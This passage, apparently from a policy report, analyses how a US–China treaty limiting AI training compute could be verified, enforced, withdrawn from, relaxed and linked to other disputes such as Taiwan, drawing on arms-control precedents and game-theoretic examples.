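L can grow along with G, because a rival that discovers the cheating may resume the race and win the prize itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, described earlier, when a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, undetected cheating raises a state's payoff from 0.50 to 0.57, but a mutual race lowers it to 0.28. G is then 0.07 and L is 0.22, so p has to exceed only 24%, even though the winner takes everything. When a catastrophe is four times as bad, G is negative, so the state complies even if its cheating would go undetected.

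The required p therefore depends on what leaders believe about the prize and the danger, and their rivals can't observe those beliefs. To be safe, negotiators would have to plan for a government that rates the prize highly and the danger low.

### What inspection gives away

Raising p requires more inspection, which can make the inspected state less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even when both would save money, mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Where no level of access meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, adds that information used for monitoring can reveal other military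 capabilities or targets.

Both superpowers have resisted inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the American drug industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention still has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet Union secretly violated the convention until defectors exposed its weapons programme.

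Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* that the trade-off is harsher when outsiders can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors then need more access. It is also harsher when the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because the same access then reveals more secrets.

AI data centres pose two problems for inspectors. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or analyse images from spy satellites, and a cloud company may do both in one building. A compute limit makes the first problem easier because it restricts the size of a training run whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. But they still have to enter buildings where military work goes on.

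*The Manhattan Trap* concludes from this that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that controls on superintelligence alone could succeed, even if the trade-off is not ideal. The deterrence condition suggests one reason. If leaders think a race would probably end in disaster, G is small, so a low p is enough and inspectors need less access.

Operators can also arrange their sites so that inspectors see less. Scher and colleagues ask the parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers. They cite the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which barred the two sides from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. A state could move its military computing into separate buildings, but if inspectors couldn't enter them, those buildings would be the obvious place to cheat. The buildings would still need a check that reveals little,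 such as a chip count combined with links too slow for large training runs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters. That might be enough for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but not for the Scher draft's limit of 10^24, which much smaller clusters could exceed.

The draft also requires each party to hand over a register of its clusters, with their locations and the chips' serial numbers. In a war, the other side could use the register as a target list. This risk matters less for the largest data centres, which satellites can already find, than for small military sites.

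### Would only one side comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while the United States complied. They write that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because it would have the force of law, while the Communist Party could make sure that nobody in China did. They add that China would gain by slowing everyone else down, since it is behind in models and chips. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access for as long as it can.

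The main reply is that a compute agreement need not rely on either country's courts. Under the Scher draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, on site and in writing, any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Each government also does its own verification. If China refused access, the United States could stop complying too.

Dodge and Hochberg think that such verification is almost impossible. They point out that a model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign with no visible change in what an inspector could count. This is a strong objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a compute limit applies to training, and inspectors can count the chips that training needs. Their preferred alternative also depends on tracking chips, and they concede that current enforcement is leaky. A treaty would at least give inspectors access inside China, which export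 controls do not.

Their historical cases also differ in what went wrong. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing effective about it, so p was high and L was close to zero. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated a treaty that had no inspections, so p was low. START had inspections, and according to Wasil and colleagues, the parties settled their disputes through diplomacy and a joint commission.

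The same rules may expose the two sides unequally. The United States has a free press, and its companies publish a lot about their data centres, while China discloses little. Suppose that inspectors and informants would expose 60% of American violations but only 25% of Chinese ones. If both sides have the same gain from cheating (G = 10) and the same loss if caught (L = 20), the agreement would deter the United States but not China. The Scher draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families to narrow such a gap, but nobody knows how many would come forward.

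China, too, has reason for doubt, because the United States may leave. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran was complying at the time, according to international inspectors, and began to reduce its compliance only as American sanctions tightened.

### Breakout time

Detection deters only if the other side can act before the prohibited training run finishes, and breakout time can be very short. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second. They could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days and 10^27 FLOP in about a month. They would pass the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes.

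Epoch AI estimates, as noted earlier, that about 2 million H100-equivalents are in China and over 14 million are in the United States. At the same rate, 10^27 FLOP would take about two weeks on all the chips in China and about two days on all those in the United States.

In practice a breakout would take longer. Most of the chips serve customers, and they are spread over many sites with slow links between them. The government would also need code, data and engineers ready to start. Even a finished training run does not by itself give a country a decisive advantage. But the government could do much of the preparation in secret before the breach, so the other side can't count on that preparation for warning.

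*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice before a party withdraws. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead.

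Four months' notice is a poor safeguard against a member that already has the data centres. In that time, a million H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The member would still have to obey the limit until the notice ran out, but if it broke the limit, the others might have only days to respond. A notice period therefore protects them only if something stops the member from starting a prohibited run during it.

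Under the Scher draft, states would gather chips at declared sites, where inspectors could watch them and other states could more easily disable them. Gathering chips does not lengthen breakout time and may shorten it, because large training runs need many chips close together. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI services running. They estimate that if states instead dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

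There are several options between watching the chips and destroying them:

- The parties could keep the chips but fit slow links between small groups of them. A cheat would first have to rewire the data centre.
- They could shut down the chips that permitted work doesn't need. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubt, but an owner who keeps the chips can switch them on again.
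- They could move important clusters to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner broke out.
- They could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or make chips depend on licences that several parties have to approve.

Breakout also gets faster as chips accumulate. Gan measures a related quantity, how long a country that is behind would need to catch up with a leader that has paused. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, which slows as the gap closes. But if compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither side has trained a better model.

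When the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors have to find a breach sooner, which costs more. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither side would agree to start. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement could last 10.9 months. These figures depend on the example's invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

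A closer rival would need less time to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The catch-up time in this model shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a cap on chip production would address the cause. A treaty that limits training runs but lets both sides keep building data centres would become less stable every month. Most proposals have no production cap, which is a serious gap.

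### Responding to a breach

The Scher draft sets up two main institutions. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, makes policy and decides by consensus. A technical body under the Council runs inspections, tracks chips and passes everything it learns to both governments. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council orders a challenge inspection of a suspected site, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

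If the accuser waits for an explanation before it asks for an inspection, about six days pass. This is quick for diplomacy, but in that time a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's limit.

The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. The Council must approve each challenge inspection and decide whether a party has broken the agreement, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The Council could discipline smaller members, but the two powers would have to rely on what each can do alone to deter the other.

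The draft allows a party with credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence to take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the party should first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards.

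Past responses to breaches were slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but sanctions and negotiations did not produce a deal until 2015. The International Atomic Energy Agency could only report Iran to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. When Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lost some of its membership rights. When Russia stopped inspections under New START, the 2010 successor to START, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Such penalties may matter to a government that plans to cheat for years, but they are unlikely to stop one that expects to finish cheating within weeks.

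Scher and colleagues cite faster and harsher precedents, such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would carry a far greater risk of war, because both countries have nuclear weapons and the targets in these cases did not.

The injured party could also resume its own AI development, or withdraw cooperation on another issue. Gan shows that a threat to resume works only if the party would carry it out, which requires it to value its strategic position more than the extra cost and danger of a race. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the party is better off resuming. When Gan instead uses the 80% risk in the scenario that the model draws on, the leader would at first rather let the other side get ahead than join the race, so no amount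 of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A government that wants an agreement because it fears AI can therefore find it hard to convince others that it would abandon the agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that great powers will stop each other from racing with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, and because each side expects this, neither tries. Delaney breaks the argument into three steps for the case in which the United States is ahead, and gives each a rough probability:

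1. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
2. If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

These probabilities multiply to about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but many things would have to go right. China might fail to notice how far American AI has advanced, or might expect to catch up anyway. It might also fear retaliation, since nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. The United States might think a threat is a bluff, or move its training to underground sites.

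Another weakness is that nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. A state can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, without giving its rival an obvious moment to strike. Supporters of Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that uncertainty also deters, and that a state could start with small cyberattacks to show where its limits are. A compute agreement could help by setting an agreed limit. It would also give both sides better evidence of whether anyone had crossed that limit, which would make a mistaken attack less likely.

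Sabotage works best against data centres that are easy to find and damage. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want data centres to be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to lack the strongest cybersecurity. Governments that fear an attack have the opposite incentive. The approach also does little about small hidden sites, because an attacker would first have to find them.

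If a state thinks it can finish before anyone stops it, the threat may fail. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that such a state might "dash for the finish line", and that others with their own chips might then join the race if they were unsure they could stop it. Delaney thinks a stable standoff depends on good verification, because without it each side is under pressure to defect first.

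### Withdrawal clauses

A party that wants to stop complying can also leave openly. Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties, and the table lists the main terms.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least to the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended without limit | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many members dispute it |
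| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | None |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
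| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |

Most arms-control treaties since 1968 let a party leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The party itself judges whether this has happened. The United States did not need the agreement of any court or council when it announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, saying the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states.

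Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without an exit clause generally has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be a ground for leaving. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Finke also warns that governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. If they have no lawful way out, they are more likely to break the agreement, or to refuse to sign it.

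The Scher draft allows a state to withdraw after 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must either send its AI clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond any precedent they readily found. Even after the state leaves, others may take protective actions against it.

The withdrawal terms are strict because a state that left with its chips could break out within days. But a government that has decided to race has little reason to spend a year giving up the chips it would need. It would probably keep them and accept the penalties, as North Korea did with its nuclear programme. The terms would be enforceable only if the other parties could already disable the chips, for instance through kill switches. Both powers would then have to accept, from the day they signed, that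 a rival could shut down computers their economies depend on.

### Relaxing the limit

The parties may also want to raise the limit because the danger has passed. Finke calls a condition for doing so a "relaxation condition", and found that no treaty in the survey states what would show that it had achieved its purpose. A compute agreement needs such a condition more than those treaties do, because its limit also holds back benefits that the parties want.

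Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether the condition tracks the real risk, whether it leaves states enough freedom, whether everyone can tell that it has been met, and whether it has worked before. None of the conditions does well on all four.

A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it isn't tied to the level of risk. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could also spend the last years preparing to train as fast as possible afterward. The limit could instead end after a long period without serious AI accidents, but that would be some evidence of safety only for the weaker models that the agreement permits. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose. The parties could wait for a joint international AI project, but any state whose participation was essential could then keep the limit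 in place by staying out.

Progress in safety research comes closest to tracking the risk, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as progress. They could ask a council of experts, though its members might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments. They could also set a technical test, such as a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one such system and never got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties had made the first result their condition for raising the limit, they would have raised it too soon.

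Finke therefore proposes to postpone the choice. The limit would take effect at once and last five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke would drop this exit if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

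The model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke starts with the limits instead, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

The proposal gives governments time to learn what they need to know, but it also makes leaving easy. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it or settle on conditions, so a government that wants to race can reject whatever the others suggest and wait for the agreement to expire. If the limit instead continued until all parties agreed to raise it, a government that wanted to keep the others back could block every increase.

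Five years is also long compared with the time a cheating follower would need to catch up. In Gan's example, the leader could pause for almost 12 months without any inspection and still restart ahead of a follower that had cheated from the first day. A second pause immediately afterwards could last only about eight and a half months, because the follower would have more compute by then. Short renewable terms would reduce what a follower could gain by cheating, but each renewal would give both sides another chance to leave.

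## How can a compute limit be made conditional on another dispute?

Governments could agree that a compute limit applies only while some condition holds. The condition might concern AI itself, the number of states that have joined, or a separate dispute, such as one over territory. Only the last of these is issue linkage, which means making agreement or compliance on one issue depend on what happens on another.

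### Conditions on AI capability and on membership

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which development stops only if a particular model looks too dangerous. It would work as follows:

1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold.
2. Any developer above the threshold must let the institutes test its model at intervals during training, with access to the model's inner workings. Auditors also check the developer's security and risk management.
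3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government concerned makes the developer pause.

In 2025, when the United States and China had just resumed trade talks, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged them to sign a treaty that would restrict nobody until AI models came close to posing a global threat. The article argued that, because of this condition, governments could sign even if they disagreed about when dangerous AI would arrive.

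The proposal's weak point is its reliance on the verdicts of AI safety institutes. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they require a pause only if the institutes find that it is not. They do not say what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. An institute may also get full access only to models from its own country, so each government might have to accept its rival's verdict on the rival's own models.

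A condition on membership is easier to check. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets the parties choose when a treaty enters into force; by default, it does so once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. A compute limit could therefore wait until the United States, China and the main chip-making countries had all ratified it. No state would then have to limit its training while an important rival stayed out, but any state on the list could delay the limit for all of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it.

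Such a rule governs only when a treaty takes effect. Unless the text says otherwise, the treaty stays in force even if withdrawals later reduce its membership below the number it needed to take effect.

### Three types of issue linkage

The economist Giovanni Maggi surveyed research on issue linkage in 2016 and divided it into three types, which Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, summarises:

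- In negotiation linkage, the parties settle two issues in one bargain. China might accept a compute limit in the same package in which the United States eases chip exports.
- In participation linkage, a state that stays out of one agreement faces penalties on another issue. Members of a compute agreement might restrict trade with non-members.
- In enforcement linkage, a breach on one issue brings penalties on another. If a party exceeded the compute limit, the other might raise tariffs.

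Negotiation linkage can help when each side would lose from one of the two deals and neither can pay the other. Suppose, in arbitrary units, a compute limit is worth 4 to the United States and −1 to China, while easier chip exports are worth −2 to the United States and 3 to China. China would reject the compute limit alone and the United States would reject easier exports alone, but the package is worth 2 to each. Participation linkage mainly affects how many states join, and enforcement linkage mainly affects how long they comply.

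Linkage does not always create such gains. In Maggi's model, it brings no benefit if the two sides value the issues in the same way and neither issue affects the other. Vaaßen reports that separate agreements are far more common than linked ones. One possible reason is that linked agreements are harder to negotiate. If two separate agreements each involve four combinations of strategies, a combined one involves 16.

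Political scientists also ask why governments link issues, a subject Ernst Haas explored in *Why Collaborate?* (1980). A government using tactical linkage ties unconnected issues together to gain bargaining power, while substantive linkage joins issues that affect each other. Haas stressed that governments redefine which issues belong together as their knowledge and aims change.

Chip exports have a substantive link to a compute limit, because a country with more chips can exceed the limit faster if it breaks the agreement. Tariffs on farm goods have only a tactical link. The dispute over Taiwan has elements of both, since TSMC's factories there supply most of the chips that a limit would control, but the sovereignty dispute predates AI.

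The choice of penalty also matters. Enforcement linkage protects the compute limit if a party that exceeds it loses access to foreign chips, but puts the limit at risk if a party that attacks its neighbour frees its rival from the limit. In the second arrangement, the injured party responds to an attack by giving up a safety measure meant to benefit everyone.

### Legal and political forms

Governments can tie a compute limit to another dispute in several ways. The table runs from the tightest form to the loosest.

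| Form | Who decides that the condition has failed? | Evidence needed | Compute limit meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty on both issues | The injured party, though the other can object | A serious breach of either part | Binding until a suspension or termination takes effect |
| Two treaties that start together | Nobody has to judge, since ratification is a matter of record | Ratification documents for both treaties | Not in force, unless the parties apply it provisionally |
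| Suspension clause naming an outside event | Whoever the clause names | Whatever the clause specifies | Binding until a party suspends it under the clause |
| Unilateral statement on ratification | The government that made the statement | Its own assessment of the event | Binding unless that government uses a lawful exit |
| Parallel talks and an unwritten understanding | Each government, in private | No agreed standard | Binding in law, but at risk if either side feels cheated |

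Covering both disputes in a single treaty creates a strong legal link between them without any special clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach is "material" if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other side may then end or suspend all or part of the agreement. If one treaty covered both chip exports and training, a material breach of the export rules could free the injured party from the compute limit.

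The procedure is slow, however. The injured party must explain its claim in writing and normally wait three months, although it can act sooner in cases of special urgency. If the other side objects, both must seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months either can ask for conciliation, but a large training run could finish long before then.

A party that withdraws from a single treaty must normally leave all of it, so a government unhappy with the export rules would have to give up the compute limit too. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2023), in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*, show that this can make separate agreements better when future gains are uncertain.

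Governments can put the compute limit and the other dispute in separate treaties, each of which enters into force only when both parties have ratified both. If the US Senate approved a compute treaty but rejected its companion on chip exports, neither would take effect. Until the treaties enter into force, states that have signed them must not defeat their purpose. Rushing to train an enormous model before the limit began might violate that duty, though a government could dispute this. The parties can also apply the limit provisionally in the meantime, but either can normally end this by announcing that it will not join the treaty.

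Once both treaties are in force, the link between them disappears unless each treaty contains a clause that suspends it when the other is suspended or ends. A breach of the export treaty is not itself a breach of the compute treaty.

A suspension clause can name an event unrelated to AI as its trigger, because the Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own terms for suspension. The parties can also choose a faster procedure than the default and limit what is suspended, for instance by suspending the cap on training while inspections continue. But they have to agree on the wording in advance, which may be impossible if they disagree about the nature of the dispute. China regards Taiwan as an internal matter, so it would be reluctant to sign a treaty that described Taiwan as a dispute with the United States.

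A unilateral statement avoids that problem, since the other side does not have to sign it. If the statement would change the government's obligations, it is legally a reservation. When only a few states negotiated a treaty and each joined on the understanding that all of it would apply to every party, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. China could therefore block an American reservation, but under the default rule it would be treated as having accepted the reservation if it did not object within 12 months.

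A government can announce how it understands the treaty's exit clause. If the other parties accept the statement as related to the treaty, it becomes part of the context for interpreting the text. If they do not, it still serves as a warning. According to Nielsen and Simpson's *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (2004), US Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of wars as possible grounds for leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while it was being negotiated. The treaty mentions neither, but its wording let West Germany and Italy take the view that the end of NATO would free them from its obligations.

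In the loosest form of linkage, governments negotiate on both issues at the same time but leave the connection out of the texts. In the 1980s, Canada and the United States negotiated changes to patent, royalty and energy arrangements alongside their free trade agreement. An unwritten link is easy to deny, which helps leaders who would face criticism at home for the trade. For the same reason, it is hard to enforce. The two sides may remember it differently, and a new government may not feel bound by it. A party that thinks the other has broken the understanding gains no legal right to exceed the compute limit.

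### What treaty law allows without a clause

Suppose a compute treaty mentions no other dispute, and one party then attacks an ally of the other. The injured side could not invoke the material breach rule, because the attacker has not broken the treaty.

It might claim a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention allows this only if all of the following hold:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
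- The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty.
- The change did not result from the claimant's own breach of an international obligation to another party.

A war over a well-known dispute would have trouble meeting these conditions. Negotiators would have known that it might happen, and the more they had discussed it, the harder it would be to call it unforeseen. The obligation would also be unchanged, since a party that had promised to stay below 10^24 FLOP would still have to do so, even if restraint had become much more dangerous. The last condition would often stop the attacker from using its own war as an excuse.

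Breaking off diplomatic relations does not end a treaty either, unless the treaty cannot operate without them. The Convention leaves open how the outbreak of war affects treaties, so the two sides could be arguing over whether the limit still applies just as fighting begins. If they want an attack to suspend the limit, they should say so in the text.

International law also limits how a government may use linkage to get a signature. A treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The United States could offer China better access to chips or threaten to restrict trade to get a compute limit, but it could not lawfully obtain one by threatening to bomb data centres.

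The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. No court could make either power obey them in a crisis. They would mainly affect what each side could credibly say to its allies and to other members of the agreement.

### Why exit clauses mention the "subject matter"

Most arms-control treaties let a party leave over "extraordinary events", but those events must be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. The phrase comes from the exit clause of the Partial Test Ban Treaty (Hansard, 1963), a 1963 agreement that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

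According to Nielsen and Simpson, the treaty's negotiators had three events in mind: a violation by a party, a weapon test by an outside state, and an explosion that nobody could trace. The Soviet Union did not want to name China as a likely tester, and the vague wording covered China without mentioning it.

The NPT copied the clause in 1968 and added two requirements. A state that leaves must also notify the UN Security Council, and it must explain which events threatened its supreme interests. During the negotiations, several governments proposed narrower or wider grounds for leaving:

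| Source of wording | Grounds for leaving | Compared with the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | A party violates or does not apply the treaty, or an outside state supplies nuclear weapons to another | Narrower, with less discretion for the state that leaves |
| Final text | Extraordinary events related to the subject matter have jeopardised supreme interests | – |
| Brazil | Related circumstances have arisen or may arise, and may affect supreme interests | Wider, because it covers future threats |
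| Nigeria, first proposal | Also covers frustration of the treaty's aims, or a refusal to join that threatens the regional balance of power | Wider, because it names regional security |
| Nigeria, second proposal | Also covers "important international developments" likely to jeopardise national interests | Widest, with no stated tie to nuclear weapons |

The final wording discourages linkage because a government has to give a reason connected with the treaty. If a compute agreement used the same clause, a party could not easily cite a quarrel over fishing rights as its reason for leaving. It might still leave because of that quarrel, but it would have to give another explanation, and other governments could point out the mismatch.

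The restriction is weak, however. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, notes that the NPT defines none of the withdrawal clause's terms and that the departing state decides for itself whether they are met. Evans adds that nuclear weapons are so closely tied to national security that almost any serious security problem could arguably count.

The main legal limit on withdrawing from an arms control treaty is good faith. Cohn (1989), in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, argues that a state's freedom to interpret the clause does not let it leave on a pretext. However, the NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a state's reasons are genuine, and the Security Council can respond to a withdrawal but cannot veto it.

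Governments have made such links anyway. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the NPT. After the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT too. When an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran announced that it would no longer observe the deal's limits on its nuclear programme, though it kept admitting inspectors.

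In a compute agreement, the standard phrase would cover some disputes more easily than others. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the main source of advanced chips, so a party could say with some justification that it related to the subject matter. That would be much harder to argue for a border war elsewhere. The phrase therefore already allows some substantive linkage while making purely tactical linkage difficult.

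Drafters who wanted more linkage could delete the phrase or list outside events that count as extraordinary. If they wanted less, they could limit the grounds for withdrawal to undeclared training runs, hidden chips and AI development by non-members. Replacing "if it decides" with a finding by an independent panel would restrict withdrawal further, but the great powers might then refuse to sign.

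The strictest precedent is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. As Finke notes, a state that is party to an armed conflict stays bound by that treaty until the conflict ends, even if it has given notice of withdrawal. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so this rule is untested on a government that has them.

### Testing a clause

Consider a simple suspension clause that links a US–China compute limit to Taiwan:

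> If either party uses force in the dispute over Taiwan, the other may suspend the limit on training compute.

If a clause let either country suspend the compute limit when the other used force over Taiwan, an invasion would clearly trigger it. But China could also send coast guard ships to turn back cargo, seize an uninhabited islet, fire missiles over the island or shut down its power grid with a cyberattack. The United States might call any of these a use of force, while China might call them law enforcement or an exercise, or deny responsibility. The clause would also apply regardless of who started the fighting, so if American ships fired back at Chinese ones, China could claim that the United States had used force and suspend the limit.

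Small incidents could cause more suspensions than war. Suppose a real attack has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, and 20 lesser incidents a year each have a 1% chance of leading one side to invoke the clause. The lesser incidents would cause at least one suspension in 18% of years.

Taiwan's armed forces, a Japanese patrol or a fishing boat captain could cause some of these incidents by starting a clash that drew in one of the parties. Some might do so on purpose, for example if a government outside the agreement wanted Chinese and American companies to start buying more of its chips. The parties could not solve this by giving outsiders duties in the treaty, because a treaty binds another state only if that state accepts the obligation in writing.

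A more careful version would name the acts and limit the consequences:

> If a party's armed forces land on, bombard or blockade Taiwan, and the other party's forces have not attacked first, the other party may suspend the limit on training compute for 30 days. The suspension begins seven days after the suspending party gives notice and presents its evidence. Declarations and inspections continue.

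This wording excludes missile tests, cyberattacks and clashes that outsiders start. It also gives both governments a week to explain an incident or pull back. Satellite images and ship-tracking data could show a landing or a blockade, but they might not show who fired first.

The parties would still have to choose who decides. If each side judges for itself, it can act quickly but can also invent a pretext. A joint council that works by consensus, like the one in the Scher draft, would let the attacker block a finding against it. An outside panel would be more neutral, but its members would need evidence that intelligence agencies might refuse to share. As a compromise, the injured party could suspend the limit on its own judgement, and a panel would review the decision within the 30 days.

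Even a short suspension could have permanent effects. At 40% of peak speed, the chips in China could in principle perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days, and those in the United States about 1.5 × 10^28. Treaty law requires parties not to obstruct a treaty's resumption during a suspension, but models trained in that time would still exist when the limit resumed. The parties could agree to lock away or delete these models, though each would suspect the other of keeping a copy. Inspections would probably become harder too, since a government at war may not want its enemy's inspectors in its data centres.

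By these figures, the United States has about seven times as many chips as China, so the same suspension would give it a much larger opportunity, even under a clause that reads the same for both countries. China might see the clause as a threat aimed only at itself.

Whether the clause deters an attack depends on how much the attacker values the limit. With Gan's values of 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for an open race, an attacker would lose 1.5 if the limit ended. A government that expected to gain 1 from an attack would hold back, but one that expected to gain 4 would attack anyway, leading to both a war and an AI race.

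If a government instead valued an open race at 3.0, perhaps because it expected to win, it would gain 0.5 from a suspension. It would then have a reason to provoke its rival into an attack, or to exaggerate an incident so that it could invoke the clause. If it had already decided to attack, it would lose nothing from the suspension that followed. The clause therefore works best when governments want to keep the limit, because a government that wants to escape the limit can use the clause to do so lawfully.

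Drafters can reduce these incentives by choosing a different penalty. The agreement could provide for suspending chip deliveries or trade benefits after an attack, while keeping the compute limit in force. Governments can reverse such measures when the fighting stops, and a party that wanted to race would gain nothing by triggering them.

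## Does linkage bring more states into an agreement?

As the chip export example showed, a state that would lose from a compute limit may still sign one if it gains enough on something else. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) argued that linkage can also work like trade, with gains for both sides, although they said most well-known attempts look like powerful countries using leverage on one issue to get their way on others.

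The table gives a similar example, in which state A wants a compute limit and state B wants a concession on a second issue:

| | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | +4 | −2 | B refuses |
| Concession alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +1 | Both accept |

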